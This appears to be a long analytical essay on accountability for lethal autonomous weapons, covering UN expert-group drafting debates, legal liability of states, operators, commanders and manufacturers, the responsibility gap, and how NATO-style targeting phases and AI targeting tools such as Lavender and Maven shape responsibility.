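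Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft included all four adjectives again. The ICRC wanted to keep them because, together with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, they implement the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. By the September session, the clause had become 40(c). According to a United Nations transcript, the chair had removed "adequate" as ambiguous and added a mention of the weapon's effects alongside its operation.

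That deletion satisfied few of those who had worried about the standard. In the debate on 2 September, recorded in another United Nations transcript, Australia, Singapore and Japan backed a French proposal to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" back. Australia argued that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. That is sensible, since no weapon is perfectly predictable and an unqualified requirement gives states a reason to ignore it. Mexico, Spain and Panama preferred the chair's text. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common-sense qualities that any responsible user would want anyway.

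Britain objected to the word "traceable". Its delegate said that engineers generally use the term for the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than for finding an accountable decision-maker, so the text could simply refer to explainability. Britain is right about the usage. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI use "traceable" for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. But explainability is a poor replacement, because the log entry for munition 7 could fully explain the score without identifying the version of the radar library or who approved it.

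Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security thought that other paragraphs already covered most of the substance of predictability, reliability and explainability, and that traceability was the least represented. They proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should keep records, "such as operational logs", sufficient to review how a LAWS functioned. This is more practical than relying on adjectives such as "traceable", because an inspector can ask to see a log.

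States have already agreed on such records for cars. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to record the time whenever the system is switched on or off, signals the driver to take over, or starts an emergency maneuver.

On 3 September the chair changed the paragraph again. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, it now required that systems "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. He also clarified the contested terms, which some delegations did not accept as agreed concepts in IHL. According to the United Nations transcript of the review conference's preparatory meeting, he presented the adopted report there and described this requirement as the basis for the measures across a weapon's life cycle. He did not use the words "traceable" or "explainable", so it is unclear from his summary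 whether the adopted report kept them.

"Can be understood" also doesn't specify who must be able to understand. If an engineer at the factory is enough, the requirement is much weaker than tracing, which requires that someone who understands also expects to answer for the result.

Armies that buy weapons abroad may have trouble getting even that far. Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that nothing in the report should be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. This protects legitimate trade secrets, but an investigator may need the data to find out why a weapon mistook a bus for a truck. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), a study for the Dutch think tank HCSS, finds that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop these systems. The study calls for stronger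 technical standards, and a good first one would list the fields that every log must contain. Until that standard exists, buyers have to write the fields into their contracts.

### Whether delegation weakens felt responsibility

An operator may read every line on the screen and still feel that the attack is the machine's doing. Psychologists have tried to measure how much people feel an action is their own, partly through their perception of time. When people press a key voluntarily and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they judge the gap to be shorter than it was, an effect called intentional binding. Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) had people avoid obstacles in a flight simulator at four levels of automation. The effect weakened as the level of automation rose.

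In the experiment closest to weapon use, Adriana Salatino and colleagues (2025) asked military cadets to play drone operators. The cadets decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to others, either alone or with advice from an aggressive or a cautious AI system. In the difficult cases the advice shifted their decisions, and with either system they reported feeling less responsible. But intentional binding became stronger in the morally difficult cases. Intentional binding and self-reports evidently don't measure the same thing, and the cadets' reports seem the better guide to how responsible they felt.

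Not every study finds a loss. Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel (2019) had people work with either another person or a machine to divide money, and the responsibility and guilt they reported did not differ significantly with the type of partner.

The largest effects are on behavior. In 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) used tasks that included reporting die rolls, with higher numbers earning more money. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75% were honest. When they only set the machine a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

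Cheating for small sums is very different from killing, and soldiers have training and superiors that the participants lacked. Still, the same people were delegating the same task, and the difference came from the kind of instructions the interface required. Someone who types "report a six" has to recognize that they are requesting a lie. A commander who sets "clear the valley of radars" as a goal may avoid thinking about the farm next to one of them. That is harder to avoid when the commander has to enter permitted targets and a minimum distance from houses.

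Telling operators that they are accountable does not reliably make them more careful. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer errors from automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998) told professional pilots that they were accountable, it made no measurable difference. The pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A line on the screen reading "you are responsible for this attack" is therefore unlikely to make an experienced crew much more careful, whereas a specific duty, such as watching the road, at least gives them something to check.

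### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish writes that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if that person had little control, and the technology keeps its reputation. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. At times the stall warning stopped because the measured speed was too low to count as valid, then sounded again when the pilots correctly lowered the nose. The pilots made serious mistakes that the aircraft's design helped to produce.

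Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) surveyed people about who was to blame in hypothetical crashes of cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. That supports Elish's argument, though a court-martial might assign blame differently because it has more time and evidence than people answering a survey.

Film of an operator's mistake is much easier to understand than a staffing decision the company made months before, as the case of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows. A camera inside the car had filmed the safety driver looking down for much of the trip. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian and gave no warning in time to prevent the crash. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. The driver was partly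 to blame, since watching the road was her job and she could have braked. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

A responsibility display can do the same harm if it assigns a duty without the means to carry it out. The gun crew, for example, has just under 3 seconds to veto a shot at a supersonic missile. If the screen names a petty officer as responsible for vetoing mistaken shots, and the gun hits a helicopter that the software mistook for such a missile, the log will show that the officer saw the warning, had 2.9 seconds and did nothing. Every entry will be accurate, but the log will make a decision by designers and commanders look like one sailor's failure to act. Making the officer tick a box before activation to accept responsibility for all effects is worse still, because the officer can't refuse without refusing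 to stand watch.

Designers can avoid much of this by showing, next to each duty on the screen, the operator's power to carry it out and the time limit for doing so, and by testing whether ordinary crews can act in that time. If most crews can't stop a mistaken shot in 3 seconds, the screen shouldn't assign anyone the duty of vetoing it. It should show the name of the officer who put the gun in automatic mode, and the log should record that officer's reasons in as much detail as the sailor's keystrokes.

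Crews who read that they won't be held responsible for a mistake may stop looking for one, and the pilots in Mosier's study who felt accountable were the ones who checked. The solution is to separate the duty to look for mistakes from blame for missing them. The navy can order sailors to stop any shot that looks wrong, and assure them in writing that nobody will punish them for missing one that a tested crew would also have missed. That assurance has to come from the navy before the watch begins, because a display can't give it.

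## Who answers in law for what the weapon does

A navy's promise not to punish its sailors doesn't bind an international court, and it doesn't settle who is legally responsible to the people the weapon hit. Lawyers can pursue the state that used the weapon, the person who carried out the attack, that person's commander, or the company that made the weapon. The legal tests differ, so a state can owe compensation for a strike even if nobody is guilty of a crime.

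A weapon cannot be held legally responsible for what it does. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS places obligations under international humanitarian law on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

### The state

Under the 2001 articles of the United Nations' International Law Commission, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The state then owes full reparation, which can include compensation. The articles are not a treaty, but courts largely treat them as customary law.

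Attributing the use of an autonomous weapon to a state is easy. What soldiers do on duty counts as conduct of their state, even if they disobey orders, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces. A government is still responsible when software chose the target, because its soldiers activated the software. Türkiye, which has doubts about much else in this area, told the expert group that the principle is "not in dispute", according to a United Nations transcript. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the group's 2022 report as stating that every internationally wrongful act of a state entails its responsibility, including acts that involve these weapons.

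Showing a breach is harder, because the rule that a state is accused of breaking may require fault, even though the Commission's articles add no such requirement. Distinction forbids making civilians the object of an attack, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks that rule. A claimant may therefore have to show that the army failed to take feasible precautions. But the claimant need not identify one guilty soldier, since several people's small failures can together put the state in breach.

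The claim also usually has to come from another state. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

### The person who attacks

A person commits a war crime only by seriously violating international humanitarian law with a guilty state of mind. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that the violation must be "willful", which usually means intentional or reckless. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification. Negligence is not enough, so a person who merely fails to notice a risk they ought to have noticed does not commit a war crime.

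Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough to convict. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has a stricter default rule. Under Article 30 of its Rome Statute, the accused must mean to engage in the conduct, and must either mean to cause the result or know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have generally read this as excluding recklessness.

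Attacking an ambulance is a separate crime under the Rome Statute. The prosecutor has to prove that the accused attacked a vehicle that was properly displaying a protective emblem, such as the red cross, and intended it to be the target. The prosecutor must also prove that the attack was connected to an armed conflict and that the accused knew the facts that made the situation an armed conflict.

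Causing a death with an autonomous weapon is not enough to make someone legally responsible for it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) calls causation a matter of fact and attribution a judgment about who ought to bear responsibility. Attributing a death to the person who caused it requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is difficult to show when the weapon misreads its sensors or behaves unexpectedly.

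The same difficulty arises when people control the weapons. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military investigated and found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but it didn't call the attack a war crime, because the errors were unintentional. It disciplined 16 people, with measures including reprimands and suspensions, and prosecuted none. Such measures are a form of administrative accountability, whose importance is overlooked, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dickinson, 2018). They can punish negligence, which the law of war crimes does not, but the military decides for itself whether to impose them.

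### The commander

A commander who orders an attack, or who activates the weapon in person, answers for that act under the same test as anyone else. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine, which covers commanders who fail to control their subordinates. It has three main elements:

1. The commander had effective control over subordinates who committed crimes or were about to.
2. The commander knew this or, under the Rome Statute, should have known it in the circumstances.
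3. The commander failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, or to have them investigated and punished.

The ICC also requires that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Command responsibility makes it much easier to convict commanders, since they need not have wanted the crimes to happen. But it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A munition cannot commit one because it has no intent, so if only the machine went wrong, the commander had no crime to prevent.

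In the Lieber Institute paper, Jensen and Sharp use the idea more loosely. They argue that commanders who can't turn a weapon off can't be responsible when it goes astray, and they compare design features outside a commander's control to unforeseeable weather. That is fair for what happens after launch. But a commander who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can recall it is responsible for that decision, just as a captain is responsible for sailing into a forecast storm.

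### Developers and manufacturers

Criminal law seldom reaches the people who build a weapon. A programmer may finish work years before the war starts and know nothing about where the army will use the software. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer could therefore be guilty for deliberately training a weapon to target ambulances, but not for carelessly labeling photographs of them.

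Victims can try suing the company instead, but national courts may not hear the case. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government didn't.

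Families of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped make the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because the deaths arose from combat. A manufacturer of autonomous weapons could expect similar protection in an American court. An army that buys the weapons has more power over the manufacturer than victims do, because it can withhold payment or demand repairs under the contract.

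### The ambulance case

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to search for mobile radars near a road. The munition attacks unless the operator stops it. Its software mistakes a clearly marked ambulance for a radar truck. The warning "possible medical vehicle" then appears on the operator's screen, and the operator has ten seconds to save the ambulance by pressing the stop button. The operator sees the warning but doesn't press the button. Two medics and their patient die.

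The table gives the likely answers for this case, then changes one fact in each row.

| Fact | State | Operator | Commander | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning with ten seconds left | Probably liable, if ten seconds was enough | Possibly guilty of a war crime, depending on what they believed | Liable only for condoning a crime by the operator | Very unlikely to be liable |
| No warning | Liable if the army tested, planned or chose the weapon badly | Not liable | Liable only if they knew of a serious risk | Possibly at fault for the missing warning, but hard to sue |
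| Broken link | Liable if the army took too few precautions against losing it | Not liable for the deaths | Depends on what they knew about jamming | Possibly at fault for a bad receiver, but hard to sue |
| Commander had disabled the stop function | Very probably liable | Not liable for the deaths | Possibly guilty, if reckless | Very unlikely to be liable |
| Known defect | Liable if the army knew and used the weapon anyway | In more trouble, if they knew of the defect | Possibly guilty, depending on how likely they knew a mistake was | Most exposed if it hid the defect |

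When a warning comes with ten seconds left, the operator's legal position depends on what they believed the target was, which no log records. An operator who recognized an ambulance and let the attack continue has broken the duty to cancel it. Additional Protocol I requires states to suppress breaches that result from a failure to act, so a national court could well convict. At the ICC, the defense would argue that failing to stop a munition isn't the same as directing it at an ambulance, and the Rome Statute has no general rule on crimes by omission.

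If the same warning had been false 30 times that week, the operator may honestly have taken it for another false alarm. An honest mistake rules out intent and leaves a weak case for recklessness. An operator who froze was at most negligent. In the earlier example of a stop command, a person needed eight seconds to notice an ambulance and ten to decide. If the army's tests gave similar figures, ten seconds was too little time for the operator, and the army has to defend its decision to rely on one.

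If there was no warning or other sign of trouble, the operator had nothing to act on, and the inquiry moves back to the people who tested the software and chose the road. If the tests were thorough and the road was normally empty, the army may have taken every feasible precaution. In that case, possibly nobody broke any rule, even though three people died.

Sometimes the picture reaches the operator but jamming blocks the stop command. An operator who didn't press the stop button can then be disciplined but isn't responsible for the deaths, because pressing it would have changed nothing. The enemy isn't to blame for them either, because jamming is a lawful and predictable way to fight. If the commander knew that jammers covered the road, the army would have to explain why it chose a munition that keeps attacking when it loses contact.

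**Disabled stop function.** A commander might disable the stop function for fear that the enemy will forge a stop command, or out of frustration with crews aborting attacks. Either way, the commander has removed a precaution that was available and working, which makes the state's breach much easier to prove. The commander could be criminally liable for their own act under a test that accepts recklessness, but not through command responsibility, because the operator whose stop button did nothing committed no crime.

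Liability for a known defect depends partly on who knew about it. An operator who had heard that the software confuses ambulances with radar trucks had good reason to believe the warning, so ignoring it looks much more like recklessness. A company that told the army about the defect has met the third condition of the contractor defense in *Boyle*. A company that hid it loses that defense and may face a fraud case from the government, but *Koohi* could still defeat the victims' claims in an American court.

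A commander may have more reason than any operator to expect that the defect will kill. Suppose that tests show one mistaken attack on an ambulance in every 200 flights. An operator who launches a single munition can reasonably expect no such attack, but a commander who orders 1,000 flights can be more than 99% sure of at least one (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). That is close to knowing that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The law doesn't clearly settle whether this near-certainty amounts to intending an attack on the particular ambulance that is hit, and a defense lawyer would argue that the commander hoped that no ambulance would be hit.

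### Failing to stop and stopping wrongly

Much of the operator's legal trouble in the ambulance case comes from having a stop button. To be liable for failing to use it, an operator must have had a duty to stop the attack, a control that worked, enough time, and some awareness of the reason to stop. War crimes law also requires intent or recklessness. Military law can punish less serious fault. In the United States, dereliction of duty covers neglect as well as deliberate failure, so a court-martial could convict an operator who froze even though no war crimes court would.

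An operator can also stop an attack that should have gone ahead. Say the supposed ambulance was a radar truck, and the radar later guides a missile that kills two pilots. The operator hasn't violated IHL, which doesn't require an army to attack anyone. Any liability comes from the military law of the operator's own country, for disobeying an order or neglecting a duty.

Jensen and Sharp would punish harmful interventions that lacked justification, but would not hold someone responsible for an intervention that was justified in the circumstances, whatever its outcome.

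The phrase "in the circumstances" has a precedent. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of criminal responsibility for devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. The judges considered the situation as it appeared to him at the time. An operator who has ten seconds to decide whether a vehicle is marked with a red cross should be judged the same way.

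Some interventions are uses of force. An operator who steers a munition away from an ambulance and into a farmhouse has chosen where it explodes, and has to take as much care as the few seconds allow. An operator who overrides the software to attack a vehicle it had rejected is in the same legal position as any other attacker. That operator would find it harder to plead a mistake, because the log would show the rejection.

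In practice, operators risk more by wrongly stopping an attack than by wrongly letting one continue, because an army has strong reason to investigate why its own pilots died after a stopped attack and much less reason to investigate a strike on an enemy ambulance. To keep operators from hesitating to stop an attack, an army could punish only stops that the operator knew were unjustified, and retrain operators who stop attacks carelessly. Some attacks would be lost as a result. That seems acceptable for a munition that hunts radars, but a gun defending a ship from missiles may need a stricter rule, since a careless stop could kill the crew.

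### The responsibility gap

In the version of the case without a warning, perhaps nobody is liable. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem for learning machines of all kinds and named it the responsibility gap. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behavior and have enough control over it. A machine that changes its own rules as it operates can leave both its maker and its user without that knowledge and control.

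Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and they no longer control a system that makes its own choices, just as parents don't control their adult children. The officer who sent the aircraft didn't order the killing and couldn't predict it. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it can't suffer.

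The two arguments fit together as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. People can fairly answer for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it well enough.
3. With a sufficiently autonomous weapon, neither the programmers nor the commander can do this.
4. The machine can't answer for the deaths, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
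5. So for some wrongful deaths nobody can fairly answer, and armies may not use such weapons.

Schmitt and Thurnher hold commanders responsible for deciding to use an autonomous weapon in a particular place. Their view contradicts premise 3. A commander may not be able to predict which vehicle a munition will strike, but can still know how often it makes mistakes and who lives nearby.

The reply works well for a weapon like the Harpy, whose program is fixed. It works less well against Sparrow's aircraft, although an officer who sends out a machine knowing that it may do anything is surely to blame for sending it. The hard case is a commander who checked everything, launched for good reasons and was unlucky. Someone is still responsible for that launch, but the launch was justified.

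**States answer regardless of intent.** On this reply, premise 2 is false, at least for states. A government can owe compensation for deaths that no official could have foreseen, much as an employer can owe it for an employee's mistake. But a state owes compensation only if it has broken a rule, and it may not have broken one when the deaths were unforeseeable.

Money also leaves out much of what people want from accountability. Human Rights Watch (2015) finds that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for fully autonomous weapons. It argues that punishing individuals deters others and shows victims that the guilty party has been condemned. Those are good reasons to pursue guilty people where there are any, but punishing a soldier who did nothing wrong wouldn't give victims justice.

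**States can create new liability.** Crootof accepts premise 3 and concludes that autonomous weapons will cause serious violations of IHL for which no individual is criminally liable. Her examples are an armed vessel that sinks a cruise ship and a ground robot that kills everyone in a village. She doesn't want to stretch criminal law to cover such accidents, and considers the weapons too useful to criminalize. She proposes making states liable for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can seek redress. Domestic tort law expanded similarly when industrial machines began injuring large numbers of strangers.

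Crootof also argues for strict liability, under which a state would pay without proof of fault. This proposal openly rejects premise 2, because liability would no longer depend on foresight or control. States accepted such a rule in the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a state absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris there in 1978.

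It is much harder to imagine states promising to pay their enemies during a war. Crootof herself notes that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force. The ICC can't order reparations for a pure accident either, because it makes those orders against convicted people and a pure accident produces no conviction.

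*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), an article with the same main title, extends the proposal to lawful attacks. It points out that civilians have no individual remedy under international law for wartime harm and that nobody is liable for harm that is unintended and lawful. The extended proposal would cover the ambulance case without a warning, even if the army took every precaution, as well as Kunduz and ordinary artillery. This wider coverage makes it fairer to victims and more expensive for states.

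**Nobody is responsible for some deaths.** Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) deny premise 1. People already accept that a well-built bridge occasionally collapses without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller think the important moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, for instance by not endangering civilians to protect soldiers.

This is the most convincing reply to Sparrow's conclusion. If one weapon kills ten civilians in blameless accidents and another kills fifty through soldiers' negligence, having soldiers to blame doesn't make the second weapon better. But this reply gives the families of the ten nothing, which is a reason to adopt something like war torts as well.

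### What states have written about accountability

The December 2025 draft has five paragraphs on accountability. Under the first, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable at all times for their decisions about LAWS, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This applies throughout the weapon's life cycle. States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command. They must also take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal means of investigating incidents. The remaining paragraph covers interfaces, instructions and training.

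Almost nobody objects to the sentence about machines. It rules out the excuse that "the software did it", but it doesn't identify who is responsible. Stop Killer Robots said in March that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

Delegates disagreed more over the details in September. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate wanted the text to say only that "accountability" can't be transferred, and to drop the sentence about the life cycle. The second change matters more because that sentence covers the people who design and buy weapons. Pakistan wanted to keep it so that states would answer for both their decisions and the consequences.

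Türkiye accepted that individuals are criminally responsible for international crimes, but thought it was unsettled how this applies when a weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target without human intervention. It therefore wanted the text on individual accountability to say what states "should" do rather than impose a duty, or at most to require them to "uphold" it. The chair replied that this difficulty was why the text included traceability, predictability and reliability. Those qualities help investigators find out what happened, but they can't establish intent if no one had it.

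Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations, which it considered interference in internal affairs, and the United States said the paragraph turned good practice into an obligation. Ukraine answered that the duty to investigate is already customary law, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting. Mozambique added that greater autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair cut the paragraph to what he called "the essence that is needed". His later summary of the adopted report doesn't give the report's wording on accountability, which may differ from the December draft.

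### Whether new law is needed

At the November review conference, Russia again relied on existing law, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side, and most participating governments thought the laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting decisions.

Both sides of the accountability debate have a point, because existing law deals adequately with an operator who knowingly lets a weapon destroy an ambulance, or a state that skips its weapons tests, but badly with accidents that happen despite careful preparation. Türkiye's position is odd because it considers the law on individual responsibility unsettled but opposes using the group's work as a basis for binding rules that might settle it.

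New rules could make it easier to hold people responsible even if they didn't cover liability. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under that ban, a commander would break the rule as soon as they activated such a weapon. Nobody would have to reconstruct why the software chose one person over another, and the commander could hardly claim not to have known what kind of weapon it was. Because the ban covers development, it would also give governments a clear rule to enforce against manufacturers.

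The ICRC's proposal would still permit a munition that seeks out and attacks radars. If such a munition hit an ambulance without warning, even though the army had taken every feasible precaution, the medics' families would probably have no claim against anyone. They would need a right to compensation like the one Crootof proposes, and the December draft contains no such right.

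## Control and responsibility before the weapon is activated

Whether an army took every feasible precaution against hitting an ambulance depends largely on what it did in the first four phases of the targeting cycle, before anyone activated the weapon. An attack is also easiest to stop during these phases, because nobody has to react within seconds and an officer can cross a target off a list without a radio link to the weapon.

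An invented mission shows what people decide in each phase. General Dahl, a NATO joint force commander, wants transport aircraft to fly through a valley behind enemy lines between 03:15 and 03:45. A mobile air-defense radar somewhere in the valley could guide missiles toward them. Dahl's staff are considering a loitering munition that finds the radar by its signal.

### Setting the objectives

Before the cycle starts, NATO's member governments, meeting as the North Atlantic Council, give the commander political guidance and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defenses or supply depots. A commander who wants to attack anything outside those sets must ask the council first (Roorda, 2015, *NATO's targeting process*).

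In phase 1 the commander turns the guidance into objectives and tasks. Nobody has chosen a weapon yet, but the governments or the commander can already forbid some uses of autonomous weapons, for instance against people or near towns. Stopping an autonomous weapon at this stage means ruling out a whole class of targets or attacks. The governments are responsible for the target sets and the commander for the objectives. The record consists of the council's directive, the commander's written guidance and the rules of engagement.

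*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, reports that political guidance is often very broad and vague. A pilot can ask what vague orders mean, but a munition attacks whatever matches its settings. Somebody on the staff therefore has to turn the guidance into settings, and may end up deciding what the general intended.

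Dahl's objective is to keep the radar from tracking the transports while they are in the valley, which does not require destroying it. If the radar's crew keeps it switched off for fear of an attack, Dahl has achieved the objective and the munition can leave without striking anything.

### Developing the targets

In phase 2, staff study the enemy's forces as a system, check the intelligence on each possible target, and check the target against the law and the commander's objectives. Ekelhof says the study alone can take months. NATO often starts late because analyzing a country's weak points in peacetime is politically sensitive. NATO forces could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of a war starting.

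The staff keep a joint target list of every known target within the approved sets and a no-strike list of places that forces must not attack. A board that includes legal and political advisers then discusses the candidate targets. The commander approves, rejects or suspends each one, for example because the intelligence is insufficient. Only approved targets go onto the prioritized list. Stopping an attack at this stage means keeping the target off that list or removing it. The staff are responsible for the accuracy of the target file, and the commander is responsible for the approval.

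This procedure works best for a specific target identified in advance. If an autonomous weapon will look for any vehicle of a certain type, staff can check the type but not the particular vehicle it will attack.

Before approving a target type, staff must check what else the weapon could mistake for it. Major Pinter, who runs target development for Dahl, finds that a civil airport south of the valley uses the same model of radar. The munition could not distinguish the airport's radar from the target by signal. Pinter puts the airport on the no-strike list and recommends keeping the search area at least 15 km away from it.

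### Target-recommending software in Gaza and Iran

Armies increasingly use software for targeting. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that Israel "banks" thousands of targets before a conflict, storing them in databases that AI helps to update, while the United States uses the Maven Smart System to manage and automate parts of its targeting. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If so, software that takes over their tasks may affect more of the process than an autonomous weapon does.

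In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* on Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew from a sample that about 10 percent of the program's markings were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

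The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently examine every target. Officers may not have followed that rule. The six officers' account is detailed enough to take seriously, but it doesn't establish how long approvals usually took.

According to the officers, the system worked by consent, meaning that a person had to approve each target before anyone bombed it. But checking that a target is a man catches very few mistakes. If the program marked a man because he was using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, he would pass that check. More time would help only if the officer also had other information, such as who had used the phone that week.

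The most serious recent case occurred in the war in Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli attacks, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

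The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The fullest account comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in the review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes Bloomberg's findings for a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed, according to that summary, but its headline goes further than the findings by naming only AI. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target.

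David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that is little evidence of how good the decision was. The reporting doesn't show how long anyone looked at the file, or whether an analyst without Maven would have noticed the school. In March, Orenstein (2026) treated the strike as an intelligence failure in *When Intelligence Fails*, and that still seems the best description. A stop command would not have helped while the people who could send it believed the target was military. The time to stop this attack was during phase 2, by comparing the file with a recent image.

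The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, although the military has not officially acknowledged responsibility. The additional AI could help if it has newer or different data, but it will probably confirm the mistake if it reads the same outdated file.

There is little public evidence that targeting software spares civilians, as its supporters hope it will. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American targeting AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Reported harm rose after the software was introduced, but that doesn't prove the software caused the increase, because the number and kind of strikes can change at the same time.

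To guard against old files, Pinter has each entry on Dahl's target list lapse after 12 hours unless a named analyst has compared it with a new image. If the staff are too busy to check an entry, the target therefore comes off the list. An entry on the no-strike list, by contrast, stays until somebody shows that it is wrong.

### Matching weapons to targets

In phase 3, planners recommend a weapon for each target and estimate the harm to civilians. They can stop the use of an autonomous weapon at this point by rejecting it. Roorda says that they should do so if the weapon can't achieve the desired effect or if using it would break the law or the commander's rules. The planners are responsible for their estimates, and the record should include the test results behind them. It should also include any refusal, so that reviewers can see when a commander has overruled the planners.

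Roorda argues that an autonomous weapon does not itself need to be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because the law judges the effects of a human decision to use it. That is reasonable for a radar-hunting munition in a nearly empty valley, but it means that civilians' safety depends partly on what the planners know about the valley. Roorda also notes that, paradoxically, a commander may restrict a more sophisticated weapon more tightly because its behavior is harder to predict, even though it can operate in more situations.

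Captain Osei, Dahl's weapons planner, rejects a cruise missile aimed at fixed coordinates because the radar moves every few hours. A jet's crew could look at the target before striking, but the enemy's missiles would threaten them too. That leaves the loitering munition, and Osei has to decide when it would be safe enough to use.

Suppose the radar is parked beside the valley road. A car traveling at 36 km per hour spends 20 seconds within 100 meters of it. About 180 cars an hour use the road by day, so on average one car is within that distance at any moment, and the chance that at least one is there is about 63 percent. At night six cars an hour use the road, and the chance is about 3 percent. Osei therefore recommends using the munition only at night.

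Osei would also prefer a munition that needs an operator's consent, but the radar transmits for only about 40 seconds at a time, and the munition needs the signal until it hits. It takes 5 seconds to recognize the radar and 15 to dive. An operator needs about 18 seconds to notice a problem and decide, and another 3 pass before a command takes effect. With consent, everything has to happen in sequence:

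5 + 18 + 3 + 15 = 41 seconds

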